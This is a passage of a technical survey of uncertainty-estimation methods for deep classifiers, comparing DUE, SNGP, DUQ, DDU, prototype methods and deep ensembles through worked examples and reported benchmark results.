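
Vincent Fortuin and colleagues added such a term in *Deep Classifiers with Label Noise Modeling and Distance Awareness* (2022). Their method is called HetSNGP, for heteroscedastic SNGP, because it lets the amount of noise vary from input to input. The network predicts a covariance matrix for the noise in the logits, which can represent classes that annotators tend to confuse. The model then averages the softmax over both this noise and the GP's uncertainty. The paper reports better results than the baselines on several shifted datasets,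 including corrupted versions of CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. Both kinds of uncertainty flatten the final probabilities, so distinguishing an ambiguous input from an unfamiliar one requires examining the two terms separately.

### Deep kernel learning and its objective

DUE comes from an older line of work called deep kernel learning, which also applies a GP to the features of a neural network but trains the two with a different objective. This objective is the marginal likelihood, the probability of the training labels averaged over all the functions in the GP's prior. For numerical labels, its logarithm is, up to a constant,

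$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\log\lvert \sigma^2 K + s^2 I\rvert \;-\; \tfrac{1}{2}\,y^\top(\sigma^2 K + s^2 I)^{-1}y$$

The first term is a complexity penalty, and the second measures how well the GP fits the labels. The bars in the first term denote the determinant, which is large when the training features are far apart and nearly uncorrelated. Without noise, it approaches zero as the distance between any two features approaches zero. In an ordinary GP the inputs are fixed, so the penalty mainly affects hyperparameters such as the amplitude. In deep kernel learning, the network can also lower the penalty by moving the features closer together.

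Van Amersfoort and colleagues build on a result by Sebastian Ober and colleagues, who showed that the fit term always equals $-N/2$ once the amplitude is optimized, so any further improvement must come from the determinant. For example, if two noise-free training points both have the label 1, and the network moves their features from a distance of 2 to a distance of 0.1, the log marginal likelihood rises by about 2.9 after the amplitude readjusts, and it keeps rising without limit as the distance goes to zero. If the labels are 1 and −1, the same move lowers it by about 2.9, because the amplitude must be much larger to fit opposite labels at nearly the same point.

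The objective therefore rewards merging training examples that share a label, although noise bounds the determinant from below and the limited capacity of a real network also prevents complete merging.

According to the paper's abstract, the objective pushes far-away inputs onto the features of training points, but the proof covers only the training points themselves. Extending the result to far-away inputs is plausible, because an extractor that maps all pictures of trucks to the same features must discard the ways in which they differ, and an unfamiliar picture that differs from them only in those ways will then get the same features too. Experiments are needed to measure how often this happens. SNGP's training loss has no determinant term and so doesn't create this particular pressure, although cross-entropy doesn't reward keeping uninformative features either.

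Earlier deep kernel learning systems were also awkward to train. GPDNN, the system that DUE builds on, reduced the features to only 25 numbers, which makes collapse more likely. Another system, SV-DKL, used batches of 5,000 examples. Both first had to be trained with a standard output layer.

### How DUE works

DUE keeps the GP and constrains the feature extractor. It applies the GP directly to the 640 features of a wide residual network and extends spectral normalization to the batch normalization layers, which SNGP does not constrain. Van Amersfoort et al. found that these layers can stretch some features by a factor of up to about 12 in ordinary trained networks.

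To avoid the $N \times N$ matrix, DUE summarizes the training set with a small number $m$ of inducing points, which are artificial points in feature space. Each has a position and a distribution over the GP's value there, and training adjusts both. The prediction for a new input then depends on its correlations with the inducing points instead of with every training example, and the matrix operations take time proportional to $m^2N$ instead of $N^3$. Since the exact marginal likelihood is intractable, training maximizes a lower bound on it. The bound increases with a better fit to the labels and decreases with departures from the prior at the inducing points. It becomes tight with enough inducing points, so van Amersfoort and colleagues expect it to encourage collapse as well.

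To initialize the GP, DUE computes the features of 1,000 randomly chosen training examples, groups them into $m$ clusters and places an inducing point at the centre of each cluster. It sets the kernel's length scale, the distance over which correlations fade, to the average distance between pairs of features. For an RBF kernel, two features at that distance have a correlation of 0.61. If the length scale were far too short, nearly all correlations would start near zero, and the GP would treat even training examples as unfamiliar. After this initialization, DUE trains the model from scratch.

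Ten inducing points are enough to classify CIFAR-10 images accurately. The network classified 95.56% of test images correctly with 10 points and 95.49% with 1,000. The average log loss fell from 0.187 to 0.180, which is within the range of chance. So few points probably suffice because the features of trained networks tend to cluster by class. But accuracy and log loss on familiar test images don't measure how well ten points describe the edge of the familiar region, which matters more for detecting unfamiliar inputs.

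The GP adds little to the running time. The paper reports a 3% slowdown compared with a softmax network, although its timings of 107 and 103 seconds per pass through the training data give about 4%. To make a prediction, DUE draws 32 random sets of logits from the GP and averages their softmax probabilities. Its uncertainty score is the entropy of this average.

### Random features or inducing points

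Van Amersfoort and colleagues object that SNGP loses an essential property of a GP by using random features. They trained both methods on a one-dimensional regression problem with a gap in the data, once with 1,000 training points and once with 1 million from the same distribution. DUE's uncertainty in the gap was similar both times. SNGP's was high with 1,000 points, but with 1 million it was as low in the gap as on the data. The extra points all lay outside the gap, so the uncertainty inside it should have stayed high.

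SNGP has a fixed number of weights, so its predictive variance can become small even far from the data as the training set grows. The posterior variance along one direction in weight space is $1/(1+S)$, where $S$ is the amount of information about that direction in the training data. If 1,000 points give $S = 0.1$, the variance is 0.91. A million similar points give $S = 100$, and the variance falls to 0.01. An input far from the data has random features that mix many such directions, so once the data determine all of them, the predictive variance is small everywhere. An exact GP with this kernel has infinitely many directions, and a finite dataset always leaves some undetermined.

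Because the number of weights is fixed, the Laplace approximation becomes exact in the limit of infinite data. Liu et al. treat this as an advantage, but in that limit the model is also certain everywhere.

The problem may arise much later in classification than in this regression test. The formula for $\Sigma^{-1}$ weights each example by $p_i(1-p_i)$, which is about 0.001 when the predicted probability is 0.999, so a million such examples count about as much as a thousand with weight 1. However, examples with such small weights also do little to lower the variance near the training data, where it should be low.

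Liu and colleagues reused the same regression problem in their 2022 paper and found a fault in the inducing-point method. Their random-feature layer behaved much like an exact GP, apart from some ripples, which arise because cosines repeat and never fade. A GP with inducing points did not return to the prior in the gap or beyond the ends of the data. Liu and colleagues say they do not mean to show that random features are better, and that newer versions of the inducing-point method may fix the fault.

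A GP with inducing points returns to its prior variance far from those points, but not necessarily far from the data. Its uncertainty therefore depends on where training places the inducing points, which may explain why the two papers disagree. Both tests are one-dimensional, so neither shows which approximation works better on the features of an image network.

In the DUE paper's comparison, DUE distinguished CIFAR-10 images from images of house numbers with an AUROC of 0.958, against 0.940 for SNGP. On CIFAR-10 classification, SNGP was slightly more accurate (96.0% against 95.6%), and both methods had an expected calibration error of 0.018. Van Amersfoort and colleagues credit the inducing points for DUE's better detection. However, the DUE and SNGP networks also differed in whether spectral normalization covered the batch normalization layers, so the feature extractor could account for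 part of the difference in detection.

SNGP is more practical than DUE when there are many classes. DUE fits a separate GP for each class. Liu et al. consider such methods too computationally demanding for ImageNet, a photograph collection with 1,000 classes, but they ran SNGP on it.

### Is uncertainty about the last layer enough?

SNGP treats only the final weights $\beta$ as uncertain and takes the feature extractor as given. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (Gillis and Trappenberg, 2026) therefore groups it with other last-layer methods. These methods do not account for the possibility that a different extractor would have fitted the training data equally well.

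Wilson, van der Heide and colleagues (2026), in *Is the Last Layer Sufficient for Uncertainty Quantification?*, tested how much this omission matters. They approximated a trained network as a linear function of its weights near their trained values. One version let only the last layer's weights vary, and the other let all of them vary. Each version is equivalent to a GP with its own kernel. The last-layer version's kernel is the inner product of two feature vectors, so its GP differs from SNGP's, whose kernel depends on the distance between them.

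The method adds random noise to the chosen weights, retrains the linear model on the training data, and repeats this several times (ten in the image experiments). The retrained models make the same prediction where the training data determine it, but elsewhere their predictions differ because the models started from different random values. The variance of these predictions is the uncertainty score.

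The table gives the AUROC of this score in five of the eight image experiments. "Errors" means separating wrong predictions from correct ones on familiar images. "Unfamiliar" means separating OOD images from correctly classified familiar ones.

| Training data and network | Errors, last layer | Errors, all layers | Unfamiliar, last layer | Unfamiliar, all layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST, LeNet | 0.881 | 0.879 | 0.887 | 0.946 |
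| CIFAR-10, ResNet50 | 0.922 | 0.906 | 0.896 | 0.896 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet50 | 0.826 | 0.770 | 0.838 | 0.792 |
| SVHN, ResNet50 | 0.915 | 0.910 | 0.904 | 0.922 |
| ImageNet, ResNet50 | 0.811 | 0.813 | 0.773 | 0.796 |

Wilson and colleagues conclude that the two versions perform equally well, and the last-layer version needs far less time and memory. On the language model GPT-2, which they trained to classify film reviews, the last-layer version took 0.26 hours and 21 gigabytes of memory, compared with 2.55 hours and 71 gigabytes for the version that uses all layers. The AUROC for finding errors was 0.823 with the last layer and 0.842 with all layers, a difference within the variation between runs. The last-layer version had the lower (better) log loss on seven of nine regression datasets, though often by a small margin.

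For unfamiliar images, by contrast, the version with all layers did better in six of the eight experiments, although its average advantage was only about 1% and the image results have no error bars. Feature collapse may explain this advantage, because the kernel for all layers also depends on the activations in earlier layers, where two inputs with the same final features may still differ. The large gap for LeNet, an old and small network, would fit this explanation, but the opposite result on CIFAR-100 does not.

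Their theoretical argument compares the marginal likelihoods of the two kernels in very wide networks. The last-layer kernel fits worse only when training examples far outnumber the units in the last layer. This is common in practice. For example, a ResNet50 has 2,048 final features, and ImageNet has 1.28 million training images. But when Wilson et al. trained small networks, the last-layer kernel had the better marginal likelihood. The theorem assumes random weights and labels that are pure noise, so these experiments are better evidence about trained networks.

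Wilson and colleagues tested SNGP only on two-dimensional data, once with three separate clusters of points and once with the two moons. Its variance rose with distance from the data, as intended, but so did the variance of the two linearized versions, which used no spectral normalization or other change to training. The network had a single hidden layer of 200 units, which probably leaves little opportunity for two-dimensional inputs to collapse. For the two moons, they also chose the noise level in the linearized versions so that the plots would show distance awareness. They did not include SNGP in their image benchmark, where collapse is a more serious risk.

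## Class centroids and feature densities: DUQ and DDU

Two simpler methods do not use a Gaussian process. *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network* (van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues, 2020) introduced deterministic uncertainty quantification (DUQ), which gives each class a reference point and measures how far an input lies from the nearest one. In deep deterministic uncertainty (DDU), Mukhoti and colleagues keep the ordinary softmax layer and fit a density to the features after training. They argue that no special output layer is necessary if the feature extractor keeps familiar and unfamiliar inputs apart.

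### DUQ: distance from a class centroid

DUQ revives the radial basis function network, a design from the 1990s. Each class $c$ has a centroid $e_c$, which is a vector of $n$ numbers, and a weight matrix $W_c$, which converts the features $z$ into $n$ numbers as well. The output for the class is the kernel value

$$K_c = \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert W_c z - e_c \rVert^2}{2n\sigma^2}\right)$$

The kernel value is 1 at the centroid and falls towards zero with distance, at a rate set by the length scale $\sigma$. DUQ predicts the class with the largest kernel value, and *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2024) gives its uncertainty as one minus that value. Unlike softmax probabilities, kernel values don't have to add up to one. If a network trained on digits receives a picture of a shoe, all ten values can be near zero, which means no class fits.

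The training loss treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question:

$$L = -\sum_c \bigl[y_c \ln K_c + (1-y_c)\ln(1-K_c)\bigr]$$

Here $y_c$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for all others. For the correct class, $-\ln K_c$ is the squared distance divided by $2n\sigma^2$, so the pull towards the correct centroid is stronger for features that are further away. The other terms push the features away from the wrong centroids. Van Amersfoort and colleagues say that older networks of this type were hard to train because their gradients became too small and their centroids were unstable. The new loss addresses the small gradients.

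To stabilize the centroids, DUQ computes them as moving averages instead of training them by gradient descent. After each batch of training examples, it updates a count $n_c$ and a sum $m_c$ for every class:

$$n_c \leftarrow \gamma n_c + (1-\gamma)N_c, \qquad m_c \leftarrow \gamma m_c + (1-\gamma)\sum_i W_c z_i, \qquad e_c = \frac{m_c}{n_c}$$

$N_c$ is the number of examples of class $c$ in the batch, and the sum runs over those examples. The constant $\gamma$ is usually between 0.99 and 0.999. At 0.999, a batch loses half its influence after about 690 more batches, so no single batch can move a centroid far. The centroids would still drift apart indefinitely, so training also penalizes large weights.

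The loss rewards features close to the right centroid but does not control where the network maps unfamiliar inputs, so DUQ adds the gradient penalty from the section on preserving distances. How much the penalty helps depends on the data. When trained on clothing from Fashion-MNIST and tested with handwritten digits as the unfamiliar inputs, DUQ had an AUROC of 0.948 without the penalty and 0.955 with the penalty at its best setting, compared with 0.843 for a softmax network. When trained on CIFAR-10 and tested with house numbers, DUQ had an AUROC of 0.861 without the penalty, below the softmax network's 0.906. The penalty raised DUQ's AUROC to 0.927 but lowered its accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 94.2% to 93.2%.

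A distance-based output layer can therefore do worse than softmax if the features are poor. Van Amersfoort and colleagues suspect that the images within each CIFAR-10 class vary so much that the network has to discard more differences to bring them all to one centroid. The penalty also slows training, but not prediction. One pass through the training data took 103 seconds with the penalty and 27 without it, compared with 21 for a softmax network.

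Developers can choose DUQ's settings without examples of unfamiliar inputs. On CIFAR-10, van Amersfoort and colleagues chose the length scale that gave the best accuracy on held-out familiar images, and the penalty strength that best separated correct from incorrect predictions on those images. This is useful when developers can't build a suitable test set in advance, and they give the example of an MRI scan that shows a new disease.

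DUQ has proved hard to train with more classes. Mukhoti and colleagues left it out of their comparison on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, because its one-against-all loss did not converge. *Nonparametric Uncertainty Quantification for Single Deterministic Neural Network* (2022) reports the same trouble on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet with a larger network, but suggests that the gradient penalty may be the cause. The paper replaced the penalty with spectral normalization and first used a pretrained feature extractor, though after careful tuning the whole network could also be trained at once. Even then, DUQ's AUROC with house numbers as the unfamiliar inputs was 0.887 ± 0.063, a much wider spread than DDU's ± 0.016.

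It is still unclear which part of the method causes the failure. With 100 classes, the loss pulls each image towards one centroid and pushes it away from 99, which could easily unbalance the two forces. But the loss converged once the penalty was removed, which suggests that the penalty or a general sensitivity to settings is the more likely cause. DUQ can be trained on 100 classes, since Liu and colleagues, in the 2020 experiments described earlier, trained it on CIFAR-100 to an accuracy only about one point below that of an ordinary network.

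### Ambiguous inputs and unfamiliar ones

DUQ's single score also mixes the two kinds of uncertainty. Suppose two classes have centroids at (−2, 0) and (2, 0) in a two-dimensional feature space, and the kernel value at distance $d$ is $\exp(-d^2/2)$. An ambiguous input halfway between the classes, at (0, 0), is 2 units from both centroids. An unfamiliar input at (2, 2) is 2 units from the second centroid and further from the first. The largest kernel value is 0.14 for both inputs, so DUQ gives both an uncertainty of 0.86.

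Van Amersfoort and colleagues acknowledge that they have no formal way to separate the two, but point out that DUQ can at least represent ambiguity by moving centroids closer together. If annotators label a scrawl as a 1 half the time and a 7 the other half, the loss is lowest when both kernel values are 0.5, which requires both centroids to be fairly near. The scrawl's uncertainty is then 0.5. An unfamiliar input at a moderate distance from one centroid can also have an uncertainty of 0.5. Only one of its kernel values is 0.5, but the score doesn't reflect this difference because it keeps only the largest value.

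Mukhoti and colleagues add that the kernel decays so fast that an ambiguous input between two centroids looks far from both. The length scale of 0.1 in DUQ's image experiments is consistent with this, since an average difference of only 0.2 per coordinate then lowers the kernel value to 0.14. *probly* (2026), which describes a software library for uncertainty estimates, accordingly treats DUQ's score as total uncertainty and does not split it into aleatoric and epistemic parts.

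### DDU: a density fitted after training

DDU descends from the Mahalanobis detector, which Lee and colleagues introduced in 2018. That detector takes a trained softmax network and computes the mean feature vector $\mu_c$ of each class and one covariance matrix $\Sigma$ that all classes share. A new input's score is its smallest squared distance to a class mean, measured relative to the spread of the features:

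$$M(z) = \min_c\,(z-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (z-\mu_c)$$

In a direction where the training features hardly vary, a small deviation counts as large. However, Mukhoti and colleagues say the detector needed several additions to give competitive results. It slightly altered each input before scoring it, combined scores from several layers, and used examples of unfamiliar inputs for tuning. They suspect it needed them because nothing prevented the feature extractor from collapsing.

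DDU instead regularizes the extractor and leaves out the additions. It works as follows:

1. Train a residual network with spectral normalization and a softmax layer, using the ordinary cross-entropy loss.
2. Run the training set through the finished network once. For each class $c$, compute the mean $\mu_c$ and covariance $\Sigma_c$ of the features, and the share $\pi_c$ of training examples that belong to the class.
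3. For a new input, run the network once to get its features $z$ and its softmax probabilities. Compute the total density $q(z) = \sum_c \pi_c\,\mathcal{N}(z;\mu_c,\Sigma_c)$, where $\mathcal{N}$ is the normal density.
4. If $q(z)$ is below a threshold, treat the input as unfamiliar and disregard the softmax probabilities. Otherwise, use the softmax entropy to decide whether the input is ambiguous (high entropy) or clear (low entropy).

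Low density indicates epistemic uncertainty, and the entropy measures aleatoric uncertainty. The threshold comes from the densities of the training examples, so setting it needs no unfamiliar inputs either.

The earlier two-class example shows how the scores work together. Suppose the classes are equally common and each has Gaussian features with a standard deviation of 1 along the first coordinate and 0.2 along the second. The softmax layer sets the log-odds of the second class to four times the first coordinate, which is correct for these two Gaussians. About 99% of familiar inputs have a density above 0.004, which can serve as the threshold.

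| Features | Largest DUQ kernel value | Density | Softmax entropy | DDU result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0), centre of a class | 1 | 0.40 | 0.003 | Familiar and clear |
| (0, 0), between the classes | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.69 | Familiar and ambiguous |
| (2, 2), off to one side | 0.14 | 8 × 10⁻²³ | 0.003 | Unfamiliar |

The softmax layer alone would accept the unfamiliar input because it ignores the second coordinate. The density identifies the input as unfamiliar because the input lies ten standard deviations from the class mean. DUQ could in principle learn a matrix $W_c$ that stretches the second coordinate, but its loss doesn't reward this.

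If the class means were at −4 and 4 instead, the midpoint would have a density of about 0.0003, and DDU would classify it as unfamiliar. This is arguably right, since almost no training examples would lie there. But DDU can identify an input as ambiguous only if the training data contain enough similar inputs.

Mukhoti and colleagues also tested whether each class needs its own covariance matrix. A shared matrix, as in the Mahalanobis detector, did better only when house numbers were the unfamiliar inputs. In all other cases, separate matrices gave a significantly higher AUROC. But separate matrices need more data, because a ResNet-18 has 512 final features and a class with fewer than about 500 examples has too few to estimate its own matrix. The fitted Gaussian then has zero variance in some directions, and the software must add a small constant before it can compute a density.

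This probably affects one of Mukhoti and colleagues' checks. They trained on growing shares of Dirty-MNIST, their mixture of clean and ambiguous digits, to see whether the density on test images rises with more data, as it should if it measures epistemic uncertainty. The average log density was about −3 × 10¹⁴ with 1% of the data and −1,279 with 10%. With 1%, each class had only about 120 examples, so much of this change may come from nearly singular covariance matrices. On CIFAR-10, where each class had between 500 and 5,000 examples, the log density still rose, from −1,715 to −325. The average softmax entropy showed no steady trend on either dataset, as expected of aleatoric uncertainty.

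### The case for leaving the output layer alone

Part of the argument for DDU is that no output layer can make up for collapsed features. If the features of familiar and unfamiliar inputs are clearly separate, one Gaussian per class may be enough to tell them apart. Mukhoti and colleagues therefore focus on the feature extractor and regard the specialised output layers of DUQ and SNGP as an unnecessary complication.

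Besides spectral normalization, DDU makes two small changes to the residual network so that it responds to more of the input. In a standard residual network, the shortcuts that halve the image's resolution read only the top-left pixel of each 2 × 2 patch, so changes to the other three pixels don't pass through the shortcut. DDU averages all four pixels instead. It also replaces ReLU with leaky ReLU, which passes on 1% of each negative value.

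Their figures for distinguishing Dirty-MNIST digits from pictures of clothing support the emphasis on features:

| Network | AUROC, softmax entropy | AUROC, feature density |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet | 0.842 | 0.714 |
| VGG-16 | 0.840 | 0.890 |
| ResNet-18 with spectral normalization | 0.830 | 0.999 |

Softmax entropy did about equally well in all three. The density ranged from worse than entropy to nearly perfect, so its usefulness depends heavily on the network. The networks differ in age, depth and design, so the table doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from spectral normalization.

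DDU needs little more computation than an ordinary network and doesn't change how developers train the classifier's output. Mukhoti and colleagues also applied it to semantic segmentation, where a network assigns a class to every pixel of an image. They fitted one Gaussian per class, treating each pixel as a separate example. A prediction took 264 milliseconds, about the same as with the plain softmax network, while an ensemble of three networks took 876.

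DDU is simple, but it doesn't combine its two scores into a single probability. Unlike SNGP, it leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged, so a system that doesn't also check the density will treat a confident wrong prediction as confident. Keeping the two scores separate may help with deferral. But the density isn't the probability that an input is familiar, and its scale varies between networks, so each network needs its own threshold.

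### Why one Gaussian model cannot supply both scores

The fitted Gaussians can also classify, since by Bayes' rule the probability of class $c$ is $\pi_c\,\mathcal{N}(z;\mu_c,\Sigma_c)/q(z)$. DDU still keeps the softmax layer because taking both scores from the Gaussians tends to give worse estimates, a problem Mukhoti and colleagues call objective mismatch.

For any model $q(y,z)$ of labels and features together, the log-likelihood has two parts:

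$$\ln q(y,z) = \ln q(y \mid z) + \ln q(z)$$

The first part measures how well the model predicts labels from features, and maximizing it gives calibrated class probabilities. The second part measures how well the model describes the features, and maximizing it gives the best density estimate. Fitting one Gaussian to each labelled class maximizes the sum of the two parts, so their gradients cancel at that maximum. Unless both gradients are zero, a small change to the Gaussians can improve the predictions while worsening the density estimate, or the reverse.

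The conflict shows up when some labels are wrong. Suppose the two classes form clusters around −2 and 2 on a single feature, each with a variance of 1, and annotators mislabel 4% of the examples. At the centre of the second cluster, the correct probability for its class is 0.96.

- A softmax layer fitted to many such examples gives about 0.96.
- Gaussians fitted to the labelled classes have means of about −1.84 and 1.84 and a variance of 1.61, because each class includes some examples from the other cluster. They give a probability of 0.99, and their density is too wide for either cluster.
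- Two Gaussians fitted without the labels recover the clusters exactly, so they give the best density. But they contain no information about the label errors, and Bayes' rule gives a probability of 0.9997.

The paper's own example has three classes in two dimensions, also with 4% label errors. A model trained to predict the labels did better on them than Gaussians fitted by class, with an average log loss of 0.179 against 0.217. It did worse on the density, with a loss of 5.30, compared with 4.76 for the Gaussians fitted by class and 4.71 for Gaussians fitted without labels.

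On CIFAR-10, classifying with the Gaussians gave 95.9% accuracy, nearly the same as the softmax layer's 96.0%, but the expected calibration error was 4.1%, against 2.2% for softmax. Temperature scaling can reduce the softmax layer's calibration error further without changing the density.

The conflict disappears if the classes form completely separate clusters in feature space, so it matters most for noisy or ambiguous data. The result also concerns models with one Gaussian per class. A more flexible joint model might serve both purposes but would be harder to fit than a mean and a covariance matrix.

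### Choosing which digits to label

Active learning tests whether a score separates the two kinds of uncertainty. The model repeatedly selects examples from an unlabelled pool, an expert labels them, and the developers retrain the model on the larger set. The model learns something new from the label of an unfamiliar example, but usually not from that of another ambiguous one, because an ambiguous example's correct label is partly a matter of chance.

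Mukhoti and colleagues made this difficult by building a pool of 1,000 clean digits and 60,000 ambiguous ones. They created the ambiguous digits with a generative model that blends two digits into one image. Each method started with 20 clean labelled digits and selected the five most uncertain images in each round until it had 300 labelled images.

DDU reached 70% accuracy with 240 labels, while the network that used softmax entropy peaked at about 50%. DUQ, SNGP and the feature density of a VGG-16 also did much worse than DDU. An ensemble of three networks did well when it selected images by mutual information, which measures how much its members disagree, but less well when it used the entropy of its average prediction, which is also high for ambiguous images.

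Density works here even though the first 20 digits are all clean and an ambiguous digit should therefore have low density at first. Once the training set contains some ambiguous digits, the density around similar ones rises, and DDU selects other images. The softmax entropy of ambiguous digits stays high no matter how many the expert labels, so a method based on entropy keeps selecting them.

The differences were smaller when the pool contained only clean digits. DDU needed 160 labels to reach 90% accuracy, and softmax entropy needed 245. The ensemble needed 155 with mutual information and 185 with entropy. DDU's large advantage on the mixed pool therefore depends on a ratio of 60 to 1, which few real datasets approach. The comparison also lacks a random-selection baseline, which would show whether softmax entropy was no better than random selection or worse. Random selection would pick,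 on average, fewer than four clean images in the first 220.

The experiment is also not a clean test of the Gaussian model. With 240 labels, each class has about 24 examples, far too few to estimate a covariance matrix for 512 features. In most directions the fitted Gaussians have only the width that the software adds, so the density mainly reflects how far an image's features lie outside the few directions in which the labelled examples vary. That distance is still a sensible measure of unfamiliarity, and it evidently worked.

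### Prototypes instead of a distance constraint: LDU and DDAR

Later methods still use reference points but don't require the extractor to preserve input distances. In *Latent Discriminant Deterministic Uncertainty*, Franchi, Yu and colleagues (2022) argue that gradient penalties are unstable, that spectral normalization requires a fixed input size, and that Euclidean distance is a poor measure of similarity in high dimensions. They wanted a method for high-resolution driving images, including tasks such as depth estimation, which have no classes to provide centroids.

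The LDU method inserts a layer of trainable vectors, called prototypes, just before the output layer. This layer computes the cosine similarity between the features and each prototype, and the output layer makes its prediction from these similarities. The number of prototypes can be chosen independently of the number of classes. Two extra loss terms keep the prototypes apart and make each input relate to several of them. A small additional network uses the same similarities to predict the size of the main network's error, and this prediction is the uncertainty estimate.

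Cosine similarity depends only on the direction of the features, not their length, so it is the same for features at (2, 0) and (50, 0). LDU's prototype layer therefore discards the distance that a Gaussian process or a density would use. The error predictor also learns only from errors on training data, and nothing forces its output to be high for unfamiliar inputs.

Franchi and colleagues illustrate their remedy for feature collapse with two small networks trained on the two moons dataset. Both reach about 99% accuracy, but a two-dimensional projection of their features shows the two classes overlapping in the ordinary network and separated in the one with prototypes. The example shows better separation between familiar classes, but it doesn't test whether unfamiliar inputs stay apart from familiar ones.

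*Discriminant Distance-Aware Representation on Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification Methods* (Zhang, Das and Kumar, 2024) proposes DDAR, which combines LDU's prototypes with DUQ's output. DDAR feeds the prototype similarities into DUQ's kernels and centroids, keeps DUQ's one-against-all loss, and drops both the gradient penalty and LDU's error predictor. It works with any type of feature extractor, whereas the argument for spectral normalization requires residual connections. Zhang and colleagues report better results than other single-network methods on image and text data. Their CIFAR-100 results are further evidence that DUQ's loss can work with 100 classes, although the prototype layer may also have helped.

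Their theoretical case is weaker. They cite a theorem that the outputs of a function with a small Lipschitz constant (the largest factor by which it can stretch any distance) concentrate around their mean, and infer that a small constant makes collapse worse. But dividing every feature by ten also divides the constant by ten and leaves an unfamiliar input just as distinct relative to the spread of the training features. Zhang and colleagues then prove an upper bound on how much the prototype layer stretches distances and conclude that the layer preserves them, but an upper bound alone does not rule out collapse.

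## The case for ensembles

DUQ, DDU and the Gaussian process methods estimate uncertainty from where an input lies in the feature space of one trained network. The case for ensembles starts from a different view of epistemic uncertainty. Many functions fit the same training data, and a prediction is uncertain to the extent that their outputs differ. A single network is one of these functions, so distances in its feature space don't measure how much the others' outputs would differ.

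A deep ensemble samples a few of these functions. Developers train the same architecture several times on the same data, changing only the random starting weights and the order of the training batches. They then average the members' softmax probabilities and measure how much the members disagree.

### Distance and disagreement can differ

In the toy case, with class A near (−2, 0) and class B near (2, 0), the inputs (10, 0) and (2, 8) are both 8 units from the nearest training data, so a distance score that keeps both coordinates gives them the same uncertainty. But two linear classifiers can fit the data equally well and use the second coordinate differently. One computes the log-odds of class B as twice the first coordinate plus the second, and the other as twice the first minus the second. At (10, 0), both give log-odds of 20. At (2, 8), they give 12 and −4, so they predict different classes.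 Among linear classifiers, the training data determine the class at (10, 0) but not at (2, 8), and disagreement between the classifiers reflects this difference, which the distance score misses.

A supporter of distance-based methods can reply that the agreement at (10, 0) depends on the classifiers being linear. A curved boundary could fit the training data just as well and put (10, 0) in class A. An ensemble only covers the functions that its architecture and training tend to produce, so its value depends on how well those functions represent the full range that fits the data.

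There is some evidence that deep ensembles capture much of the epistemic uncertainty. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) compares them with the bootstrap, which, unlike a deep ensemble, resamples the training data for each member. It splits the bootstrap's variation into parts due to the data sample and to randomness in training. A deep ensemble captures only the training part, but that part appears to be larger. In their survey, Gillis and Trappenberg call deep ensembles the gold standard because separately trained networks can reach quite different solutions, but they also rate DUQ, DDU and DUE as top-tier for OOD detection.

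### Splitting the entropy

An ensemble can separate disagreement from ambiguity. Let $p_m$ be the class probabilities from member $m$, $\bar p$ their average over $M$ members, and $H[p] = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$ the entropy. Then

$$\underbrace{H[\bar p]}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{I}_{\text{disagreement}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H[p_m]}_{\text{mean member entropy}}$$

The term $I$ is the mutual information between the label and the choice of member. It measures how much the uncertainty about the label would fall, on average, if one knew which member to believe. It is zero when all members give the same probabilities. With two members and two classes:

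| Members' predictions | Total | Mean member entropy | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) | 0.693 | 0.325 | 0.368 |
| (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.5) | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| (0.99, 0.01) and (0.99, 0.01) | 0.056 | 0.056 | 0 |

The first two rows have the same average prediction, so total entropy can't be used to tell them apart. In the first, the members are each fairly confident but disagree, which suggests that the training data don't determine the answer. In the second, the members agree that the input could belong to either class, as they should for an ambiguous digit.

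Mukhoti and colleagues show the same split with five networks trained on one-dimensional data. The labels are mixed around −4 and 4, and the interval from −2 to 2 counts as out-of-distribution. Total entropy is high in all three regions, but mutual information is high only in the interval. On curated image datasets, total entropy has often detected unfamiliar inputs better than mutual information. Mukhoti and colleagues explain that these datasets contain few ambiguous images, so high total entropy nearly always comes from unfamiliarity.

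### Why one network's softmax entropy is unreliable

In the same experiment, the individual networks' softmax entropies in the middle interval ranged from low to high. Mukhoti and colleagues prove that an ensemble's disagreement implies a problem of this kind. Suppose the disagreement is higher for input $x_1$ than for input $x_2$ by more than $\delta$, while the total entropies for the two inputs differ by at most $\epsilon$. Then some members have a softmax entropy that is lower for $x_1$ than for $x_2$ by more than $\delta - \epsilon$.

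The proof follows from the split. If the totals are nearly equal and $x_1$ has more disagreement, then $x_1$ must have a lower mean member entropy, so at least some members must have lower entropy on it. In the table, every member has an entropy of 0.325 on the unfamiliar input $x_1$ and 0.693 on the ambiguous one, so any member used alone would rank $x_1$ as more certain.

The proposition assumes similar totals, and without them every member can get the order right. For example, a clear familiar image, as in the last row, has an entropy of only 0.056, so each member still ranks the disputed input as more uncertain. Even with similar totals, the proposition guarantees only that some members get the order wrong, and they may be rare.

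The proposition also doesn't count against feature density, which is a different score from softmax entropy. Mukhoti and colleagues use the proposition to argue that a single network needs a separate density estimate. In their test with growing training sets, the negative log density tended to fall along with the mutual information of a five-network ensemble. The correlation was 0.81 on Dirty-MNIST and 0.96 on CIFAR-10. But each figure comes from averages at only three training-set sizes, so we can't tell much from it about whether the two scores agree on individual images.

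### Members that make the same mistake

*Agree to Disagree* (2022) points out that an ensemble can be uncertain about an unfamiliar input even when every member is wrongly confident, as long as the members predict different classes. This fails if all the members discard the same information, and training more networks in the same way would not help. For example, if every network in the toy case ignores the second coordinate, the total entropy at (2, 50) is only 0.09 and the disagreement is zero.

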